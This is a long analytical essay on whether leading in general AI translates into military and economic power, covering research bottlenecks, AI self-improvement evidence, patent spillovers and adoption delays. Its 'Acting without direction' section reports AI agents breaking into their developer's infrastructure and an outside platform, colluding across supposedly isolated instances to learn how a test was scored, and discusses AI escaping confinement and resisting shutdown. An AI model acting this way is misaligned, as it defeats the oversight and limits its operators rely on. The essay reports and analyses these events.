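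Jet engines, with their long test runs, are at the other extreme. Undersea sensing falls in between. A better program for analysing existing recordings could come quickly. A better superconductor would take longer, because someone has to make it in a furnace, build it into a detector and try the detector at sea in different seasons. Factories then have to produce enough detectors to watch an ocean. The calculation above covers only research, so it leaves out this production stage.

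Enthusiasts can fairly reply that AI might also reduce the time spent on experiments, by choosing them more cleverly so that researchers need fewer, or by replacing some with computer simulations. If it halved the time for experiments in the first example, the project would go 1/(0.1 + 0.08) ≈ 5.6 times faster, above the supposed limit of five. This reply works best where scientists already understand the physics well enough to simulate it, and less well for new weapons, as the makers of the F/A-18 found.

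A lead in general AI would therefore probably produce leads in some technologies much faster than in others. The gains would not necessarily go to one country, either. Neil Thompson, one of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed, expects that if AI starts making discoveries, new places will produce new things, which could upset the balance of power without favouring the country that built the AI.

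### Replacing skilled people

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025) drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd.

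Such a model would undermine much of the reasoning about earlier technologies, which assumes a need for people who take years to train, such as the signallers Russia lacked in 1914, Ding's software engineers or Gilli and Gilli's fighter designers. If a government could get the equivalent of those people by buying chips and electricity, it could make up for weak schools and a short industrial history much faster than Russia could.

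The same substitution could help people without state backing. Mitre warns that AGI could become a "malicious mentor", explaining to a nonexpert each step in making a dangerous weapon, such as a computer virus. He accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but notes that advances in related fields are also making such weapons easier to build.

The argument assumes that a state with a large supply of machine intelligence can use it, and so far the evidence that it can is poor. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI chips. These chips could run the best reasoning models and produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. Yet they judge that output on that scale has not changed the foundations of any nation's power.

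Pruet and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may not be capable enough, in which case better ones could suddenly make a difference. Or organisations may not have learned how to use them, just as the first factory owners to buy electric motors hadn't learned how to use those. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. If Danzig is right, general AI will spread much as electricity did, at least at first.

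AI could also have enormous economic effects while people are still working. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI, a research group, in which AI doubles world productivity in three years. The model assumes that AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far, and productivity starts to rise before AI can do every task. Nobody knows whether the 2,500 figure is right, so the result is better evidence of how much depends on that assumption than of what will happen.

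### Speeding up its own development

The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, turned this into a simple relation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

**Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

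Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people supply the effort, it grows slowly. Once the AI supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Progress then accelerates, unless the remaining problems become harder just as quickly. Earlier technologies also contributed somewhat to their own improvement, since engineers use computers to design computer chips, but people still had to do most of the designing.

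In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AGI to make it possible to run many millions of automated AI researchers, which might achieve a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less. He recognised that a shortage of computing power for experiments and any tasks they could not yet do would slow them down, but he thought they would still make progress several times faster than people.

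The weakest premise is that extra effort keeps producing large gains. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three links, which makes the premise easier to test. Better models have to supply more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort even if the number of chips stays the same, and that effort has to produce better models.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the labour. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent here is a program that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing code. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this does not mean that the organisation produced 3.1 times as much research. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half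 of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers hardly used agents for high-level planning. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had more computing power.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

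These are large gains for seven months. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably avoid the ones they expect an agent to fail, so the percentages do not measure how much of the whole research process AI can do.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looked more directly at the pace of progress. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in computing did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration,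 which would mean that AI help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 times if METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the team reached its judgement.

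There is also a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and it may have got the same one-off benefit later. If AI assistance is the cause, the pace should keep rising at both companies as their agents improve, but a one-off benefit would leave progress steady at the new rate.

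Pretraining loss, a different measure, also shows a sharp change. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text before developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times faster.

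The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the old rate cut perplexity by about 2 percent a year and the new one by about 14 percent. This sevenfold increase is in the rate of improvement on one measure, and it doesn't mean that AI became seven times better or improved seven times faster in every respect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of what the measure misses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had nearly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from later training by trial and error.

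The two kinds of measure also give different results for 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss breaks from its earlier trend but that two capability indexes do not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but adds that the sample of code was small.

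Even a real fall in loss does not show what caused it. Another LessWrong writer, gw (2026), thinks in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. This would explain a sudden drop without any help from AI. Of the two METR analyses, the study of Anthropic is therefore better evidence for self-improvement, despite the missing data, because it at least included an attempt to separate the causes.

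Davidson concludes from that study that better models supply much more research labour than he had thought. A doubling of the pace without a matching increase in computing is also evidence against economists' expectation that bottlenecks would appear almost at once. But he still thinks a shortage of computing for experiments could slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Cotra (2026) is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

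AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. But a large training run can still take months, and the chips come from factories that take years to build. OpenAI expects the bottlenecks to be computing and the tasks that are hardest to automate. This follows from the earlier 80 percent example, where making the thinking ten times faster raises the share of time spent on experiments from 20 percent to 71 percent (20 of the remaining 28 parts).

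Clever design may also matter less than one would expect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. AI can help filter and write training data, but it cannot make new real-world measurements available any faster. The experiment used very little computing power by current standards, and the balance between data and design may differ in the largest models.

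### Acting without direction

Every technology discussed so far does nothing until someone uses it, or at most keeps doing what someone started. A drifting mine may sink a neutral ship and a released germ may infect the attacker's own troops, but neither makes plans. Mitre thinks an AGI might be autonomous enough to count as an independent actor in world affairs. It might escape the computers its developers confined it to, and might resist attempts to switch it off.

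Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any goal would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running and gained more resources, so it might seek both even if nobody had asked it to. His argument holds only if the AI has lasting goals that differ from its operators' goals and pursues them well enough to defeat the operators' safeguards.

Agents have already gone beyond what their operators wanted, though for narrower ends. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Agents in one of its security tests had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated that August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be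 trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

The agents cooperated on a plan that nobody had given them, which no jet engine or power station has ever done. They were still a long way from being an independent power, because people noticed and stepped in.

This argument bears on power differently from the other three, because a state gains little from a weapon that may not do what the state wants. Commanders who cannot predict an AI's behavior have good reason to keep it away from their most important decisions, which would reduce the value of a lead. Loss of control could also harm every country, as an engineered pandemic could. The ability to act alone is therefore a strong reason for governments to treat general AI separately, but a weak reason to expect the leading country to dominate.

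### Gradual, abrupt and uneven change

How much these arguments matter to a defence planner depends partly on how suddenly the effects arrive. Pruet and colleagues describe two extreme cases, one in which capabilities improve smoothly as developers spend more on computing, and another in which a small increase in resources produces a jump in capabilities.

They use planning to show how a jump could happen. Suppose a general moves supplies to a new port, which looks good for the next five moves but leads to disaster on the sixth. A planner that can look only five moves ahead will fall into this trap, while one that can look six ahead will avoid it and could set the same trap for an enemy. A slight improvement in foresight then changes the outcome completely. This is convincing for chess, where both players see the whole board, but looking further ahead may help much less in war, because a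 planner has to guess where the enemy is and what it will do, and the errors grow with each move.

RAND's five problems include both sudden and slow change. Mitre's first problem is a "wonder weapon" that appears suddenly, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to retaliate in kind. His second is a slower "systemic shift" in the balance between, for example, forces that hide and forces that search, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. For this slower change, he agrees with Ding that adopting a technology has usually mattered more than inventing it first. The third and fourth problems are the nonexpert with a malicious mentor and the AI that acts alone. The fifth is instability, because a government that merely believes a rival is close to AGI might act rashly or even strike first.

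Mitre does not say which problem is most likely. Pruet and colleagues give special attention to a case between the extremes that they call "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's figures for its own agents fit this case, with success rates ranging from 79 percent on one kind of work to 25 percent on another, although models have tended to improve at many tasks together.

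The bottleneck calculation is another reason to expect uneven change. An AI that was equally good at every kind of thinking would still speed up codebreaking far more than engine building, because codebreaking is mostly thinking. A country with such an AI might read its rival's messages for years before it had a better fighter jet.

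## Whether advances carry over from one field to another

Economists call it a spillover when knowledge or capability gained in one field raises performance in another. A country that could read its rival's messages would gain even more if the same skill also gave it quieter submarines and new medicines. Spillovers happen in different ways. An inventor may build on someone else's discovery. A manufacturer may sell carmakers a part designed for a missile, or sell an army a part designed for telephones. A single AI model may do the work of both a codebreaker and an engineer, so improving the model improves both kinds of work.

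These routes affect power differently. Foreign inventors can read a published discovery as easily as domestic ones can, but a government can at least try to stop the export of a part. A company can keep a model on its own computers, though others may soon train one nearly as good.

### How patents record the reuse of knowledge

A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on. If patent B cites patent A, B's inventor has often learned something from A's, although patent examiners add some of the citations themselves. Economists can therefore estimate how widely an idea has spread by looking at who cites it. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, do this with a generality index:

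**G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)**

Each *s* is the share of a patent's citations that come from one field. If every citation comes from the same field, that share is 1 and G is 0. If ten fields each supply a tenth of the citations, each *s*² is 0.01, the squares add up to 0.1, and G is 0.9. G is the chance that two of the patent's citations, picked at random with replacement, come from different fields.

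The index is too low for patents with few citations. A patent with two citations from two different fields scores only 0.5, even though its citations are as spread out as possible. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations, which raises the score to 1. The correction works on average but makes the scores of these patents erratic, since a patent with two citations can score only 0 or 1. Almost half of all patents receive one citation or none and so have no corrected score.

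Hall and Trajtenberg selected the 780 most cited of nearly three million American patents. The most general of these were mostly chemical patents, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many classes but gives some branches of physics only one. A chemical idea taken up in closely related work therefore seems to have reached a new field.

Hall and Trajtenberg then looked for patents that ranked in the top fifth of the 780 on three measures: the patent's own generality, the generality of the patents citing it, and the growth of its patent class over the next five years. Only 20 patents qualified, and 18 of them concerned information technology, especially software and internet commerce. The other two covered a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment, and surgical stitches that dissolve in the body. One of the internet commerce patents dates from 1983, and its inventor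 is unlikely to have designed it for online shopping. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore treat the 20 patents as signs that a general-purpose technology was spreading, not necessarily as its source.

The index has other faults that no correction removes. It treats two kinds of optics as being as far apart as optics and farming. Chipmakers began collecting patents in the 1980s to fend off lawsuits and bargain over licences, which may have inflated citations in computing. Many inventions, including most military secrets, are never patented.

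### Electricity, computing, AI and biotechnology compared

Electricity, the best-known general-purpose technology, failed a test of this kind. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined citations to 1920s patents owned by publicly traded companies and concluded that electricity was not a general-purpose technology. Computerised citation records begin only in the mid-1970s, so an electrical patent could score well only if inventors were still citing it half a century later.

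Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, suggests that a measure may be faulty if it excludes electricity, the clearest example of a general-purpose technology. He used data from the period when the patents were issued, such as the growth of electrical patenting and the kinds of technology that inventors combined with electricity. By his measures, electricity qualified as a general-purpose technology. Electrical inventions rose from about 2 percent of American patents in 1860 to nearly 10 percent in 1930, and counties where electrical invention spread also had higher incomes and wages. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) goes further and rejects patents as a way to judge effects on productivity. It instead uses Swedish industrial statistics, which show that electrification made industries more energy-efficient where they used electricity for several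 purposes.

The first difficulty with AI is deciding which patents count as AI patents. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applies four definitions to American patents granted between 1990 and 2019. The narrowest definition covers 54,000 patents and the broadest covers 595,000. Only 1.4 percent of the patents that met at least one definition met all four. The generality scores below use broad fields such as chemistry and electricity. Where the study gives two different averages for a group, the table shows both.

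| Group of patents | Generality index |
|---|---|
| AI, chosen by keywords | 0.81 |
| AI, chosen by citations to scientific papers | 0.77 |
| AI, as the World Intellectual Property Organization defines it | 0.76 |
| AI, as the US patent office defines it | 0.73 |
| Biochemistry and genetic engineering | 0.74 or 0.78 |
| Computing | 0.62 or 0.70 |
| All patents | 0.82 or 0.83 |

At face value, biotechnology is about as general as AI, and computing is less general than either. This ranking contradicts Ding's comparison, in which machine-learning patents drew citations from a much wider range of fields than biotechnology patents. It is also hard to reconcile with the spread of computers to nearly every office over the last fifty years.

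This is partly because patents record invention rather than use. A bank that moves its accounts onto computers changes how it works but files no patent. The index can also score a group of patents higher than any patent in it. Suppose a group contains two patents with the same number of citations, one cited only by chemists and the other only by electrical engineers. Each patent scores 0, but the group scores 0.5. This is why all patents together score higher than almost any single technology.

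Hötte and colleagues therefore also count how many fields cite each patent on average. All four groups of AI patents are cited by more fields than the average patent, but biochemistry patents also rank high. AI patents grew by 12 to 15 percent a year and biochemistry patents by 8 percent, though the comparison covers so few years that the difference could be due to chance.

Their data end in 2019, before generative AI became widespread. The OECD has since judged that it appears to have the defining traits of a general-purpose technology. But generative AI patents were still concentrated in a few areas up to 2023. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports 32,780 patents in software, compared with 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance.

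At least one biotechnology invention looks general-purpose in its own right. Petralia cites a 2012 study by Maryann Feldman and Ji Woong Yoon, who found that the Cohen–Boyer method, the 1970s technique for joining DNA from different organisms, has the traits of a general-purpose technology.

A much larger study supports Ding's view that digital technology changes biology more than the reverse. In *Invention Machines*, Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2017) analysed 90 million patents from about 160 patent offices to find technologies that help people invent in other fields. Medical technology received fewer citations than other kinds of instrument for most of the century. Patents on analysing biological materials became more influential from the 1980s, but the most cited of them also tended to fall under data processing or digital communications.

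Koutroumpis and colleagues also found that computers had less influence than one might expect. Control instruments, which keep a machine at a set speed or a furnace at a set temperature, drew more citations than average throughout the period. The influence of digital communications rose steeply after 1970, while that of computers rose less and did not last as long. Computers may change other industries mainly when people connect them to machines or to each other, and the patent office classifies such connections under another heading.

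Patents cannot reliably rank these technologies, but they do weaken the claim that biotechnology is a narrow field like jet engines, because biotechnology patents are cited in about as many fields as AI patents are.

### What defence and space research gave everyone else

Supporters of aerospace often point to its by-products. Corrado, Grassi and Paolillo (2025), in *Technology Spillovers from the Final Frontier*, separate what a space programme produces directly, such as satellites, from inventions that other industries later adopt, such as solar cells and memory foam. They used patent citations to model how American space inventions have influenced the rest of the economy since the 1960s. The effect on innovation and growth was positive but strongest in the 1960s and 1970s, so it is weak evidence for the value of a lead in aerospace today.

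Recent figures for aerospace as a whole are scarce. The Aerospace Technology Institute, which supports aerospace research in Britain, accepted that the evidence was mostly qualitative (ATI, 2021). It put the average return to society on research spending in general at about 70 percent, much more than the firms themselves earn. This is a good reason to subsidise research, but because the figure isn't specific to aerospace, it doesn't justify favouring aerospace over other fields.

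The effects of government research funding are hard to measure because governments may favour industries that were going to grow anyway. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen addressed this problem by studying changes in national defence research budgets, which happen mostly for political and military reasons. When a budget rises, aerospace usually gains far more than the food industry because it always receives a larger share. Moretti and his colleagues used these predictable differences to compare industries across OECD countries, and also compared French firms.

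"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led firms in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 percent more on their own research. Military money therefore attracted private money instead of replacing it. The productivity gain was much smaller, as extra defence research worth 1 percent of an industry's output added less than a tenth of a percentage point to its annual productivity growth. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries, so some of the benefit went abroad.

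In *Moonshot* (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used declassified American intelligence on Soviet space technology, together with older patents, to identify the places and industries already suited to space work. They then compared how these and other places grew once NASA began spending on the race to the Moon. Manufacturers in space-related industries produced more, hired more people and invested more, but the effects were about as large as those of other government spending.

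Space research may have produced useful knowledge despite this result, because an invention that helped the whole country equally would be hard to detect by comparing one place with another. But anyone who defends a space programme by pointing to its by-products has to explain why the money would not have done as much good elsewhere.

*Assessing the innovation capability of EU companies* finds that later civilian patents cited 41 percent of military inventions. The share was highest for American inventions, at 63.9 percent, but the overall share has been falling. American inventors were the main users of European defence inventions. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, a European government that paid for such research created an externality but may have kept little of the national advantage.

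### Civilian companies as suppliers to the military

During the Cold War, parts often moved from military to civilian products. Ding and Dafoe cite work by the historian Thomas Misa on how the US Army Signal Corps helped develop the transistor. The integrated circuit puts many transistors on one chip. In 1962 the US government bought practically all integrated circuits, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, but by 1968 it bought little more than a third by value. By then, military orders had paid for the early factories, and makers of computers and calculators were becoming the larger customers.

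Ding and Dafoe note that armies have supported the early development of several general-purpose technologies, though such support is not always necessary.

According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research and development in 2016, more than seven times as much as all other OECD countries combined, and was expected to spend about $140 billion in 2025. But American private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest computing companies spent several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. These sums are not strictly comparable, because buying chips for a data centre is not research in the usual sense. Even so, a defence ministry can no longer assume that its own laboratories have the best computers.

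In the war in Ukraine, both sides fly large numbers of small, relatively simple drones built from motors, cameras and chips that manufacturers developed for hobbyists, phones and cars. Because both sides can buy these parts, the advantage goes to whoever assembles more drones and changes the designs faster. A civilian part gives one side a lasting lead only if the other cannot get it, as Russia found with electrical equipment in 1914.

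Patent records show inventions carrying over between civilian and military fields in both directions. Between 2002 and 2015, civilian inventions that contributed to military ones outnumbered military inventions that contributed to civilian ones by about four to one. But there were more than a hundred civilian inventions for each military one, and only 1.4 percent of civilian inventions had a recorded military use. Because armies use such a small share of civilian inventions, it is hard to know in advance which civilian industries they will need.

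### AI abilities that rise together

When one AI model performs many tasks, an advance can carry over from one field to another without an inventor reading a patent or a factory adapting a part. Pruet and colleagues observe that new models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. They infer that, if this continues, the group that first reaches one important threshold will be the first to reach many.

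Test results support the observation. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared about a hundred language models on standard tests, including general knowledge, reasoning and programming. A model that was good at one test was usually good at the others. A single underlying score, chosen to account for as much of the difference between models as possible, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three such scores together explained about 97 percent.

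The inference about who will be first is weaker, because the hundred models ranged from very small to very large. Height is a good guide to vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, since older children are taller and know more words, but it is almost useless among adults. In the same way, a general score may separate large models from small ones but fail to show which of three leading companies will be first at a particular task. In late 2025 Epoch AI found a second pattern, in which some models were unusually good at working as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and at understanding images. It called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly.

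In November 2026 different companies reached different thresholds first. A mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast computers can multiply large matrices (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). It is safer to infer that a company near the front in one kind of thinking will be near the front in many than that it will be first in all of them.

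Abilities may also improve together without contributing to one another. A company that buys more chips can train its next model harder in mathematics, programming and writing at once, just as a rich school may have both a good orchestra and a good football team. Finding real transfer requires looking for improvement in an ability that developers did not train for directly.

Skill at attacking computers is the best candidate for an ability that improves through advances in other fields. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model to find and exploit flaws in software, and that the ability had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. OpenAI, by contrast, had described GPT-5.3-Codex two months earlier as its first model directly trained to identify such flaws.

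Anthropic's account is good evidence that skill can carry over between closely related tasks, since a programmer who understands code well enough to repair it already has much of the knowledge needed to break it. It is much weaker evidence for transfer to distant tasks, such as casting turbine blades. Outsiders also cannot inspect the training data, which may have contained many examples of attacks even if nobody chose them to teach the model how to attack.

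### Mathematics, codes and physics in 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed the result by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the proof depended on human expertise as well as on Claude, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

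The mathematical ability needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help someone break codes, although the proof itself would not. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Some newer systems use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is very hard to find the point closest to a given position. Cryptographers chose these problems because they expect them to be too hard even for quantum computers, which could break many older codes.

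The same mathematical skill can help people both make and break codes. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices based on results from an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer and works only on certain lattices with extra structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American lattice-based standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

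Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards. The companies had told the US government first. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). The companies are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, so the public cannot yet judge how much an intelligence agency could do with the weaknesses.

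Neither company's business is codebreaking, but any intelligence agency would want to know of such weaknesses. The two companies found them separately, which suggests that a third company, possibly in another country, could find them too.

Physics is a broader test because its problems describe nature and not only numbers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

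These problems were well defined, and each had a final answer to compare. Somebody had already decided what was worth calculating and which features of the world to leave out. An engineer designing a submarine detector has to make those decisions first, and may not find out that one of them was wrong until the detector is at sea.

### Physical work and work that is hard to check

A person or a computer can check an answer to a hard problem in mathematics, codes or theoretical physics without waiting for a real-world result. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning, given enough data and computing power, will solve any problem for which people can measure success. So far, models have improved more on problems with a clear right answer, partly because of how developers train them. A model can attempt a million proofs while a program checks each one, but nobody can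 grow a million cell cultures to find out which of its instructions work best.

The same model can therefore do very well at one kind of work and badly at another. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the physics problems and broke into a simulated company network in British government tests, but it completed only about 21 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. The index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as product designs, architectural plans and animations. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's.

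Results on the index have improved quickly, however. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No program can check an architectural plan as reliably as a proof, so progress has been slower, but it has not stopped.

Images are another weakness. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slight variations of a question. Visual mistakes caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with images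 than with text.

Such mistakes matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 97 percent of the time and never notices its errors, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 54 percent of the time (0.97^20). Automated tests at each step can catch many errors in software, but a technician who misreads a gauge may ruin a week's work before anyone notices.

The best direct evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses. All of them worked in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Four of those with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6 percent). Because so few people finished, the trial had little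 chance of detecting a difference in completion rates.

The novices with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the data were compatible with anything from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great deal. The models date from mid-2025, when the best agents would have completed hardly any of the freelance projects that Fable 5.2 can now do.

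| Kind of work | How people check it | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A computer checks every step | Riemann hypothesis proved, 2026 |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Compare the final answer | 49 of 50 right, 2026 |
| Everyday questions, many with images | Compare the answer | 96–98 percent on one try, 86 percent consistently, 2026 |
| Freelance projects | Human judges compare it with professional work | 41.3 percent as good, 2026 |
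| Novices' laboratory biology | See whether the experiment worked | No significant benefit, 2025 models |

The table mostly fits the idea that transfer weakens as work becomes physical or hard to check, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributes. A jet engine test is physical and gives a clear result, though slowly. A plan for negotiating with a hostile government needs no machinery, but historians may still disagree decades later about whether it was a good one. The trial with novices also measured how well people followed an AI's advice, which depends on their manual skill and patience as well as on the AI.

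The evidence that AI helps little with physical work is also the oldest, and it concerns beginners. An experienced engineer with a well-equipped workshop might gain much more from the same advice, being able to recognise bad suggestions and carry out good ones. If so, AI would help most in countries that already have good engineers and workshops, and a lead in AI would add to a country's strength in aerospace or biotechnology but not substitute for it.

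Command in war is both physical and hard to check. Armies can practise in simulations, and an AI can play millions of simulated battles, but it learns only what the designers of the simulation knew about war. Even a victory doesn't prove that the plan was good, since nobody can fight the same battle again with a different one.

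## How long a general technology takes to change military power

Electricity took about half a century to go from the first industrial dynamos to large gains in factory productivity, and Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change armed forces just as gradually. An AI that could plan a campaign well would be no use to a general who did not trust it, or whose staff could not get their reports into it. Ding and Dafoe think many strategists mistake fast progress in a technology for fast adoption. They cite, for example, a 2017 study in which Greg Allen and Taniel Chan advised the Pentagon to rethink its spending on ships and aircraft because of what AI might do over the next 10 to 20 years.

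If a general technology takes decades to change military power, a state with the best AI model today could still lose to one that trains more people to use slightly worse models. The quality of the model matters much more if the change takes a few years.

### How long earlier technologies took

For much of the eighteenth century, steam engines did little except pump water out of mines. They became a general source of power for factories, railways and ships only in the nineteenth century. Computers also started slowly. In the late 1940s the US Department of Commerce estimated that about 100 large machines would meet the whole country's needs. By 1987 computers were common, but the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

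| Technology | Starting point | Large effect on productivity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's improved engine, 1769 | After 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity | First industrial dynamos, 1870s | 1920s | About 50 years |
| Computers, counted from the first electronic machines | 1940s | Late 1990s | About 50 years |
| Computers, counted from the microprocessor | 1971 | Late 1990s | About 25 years |

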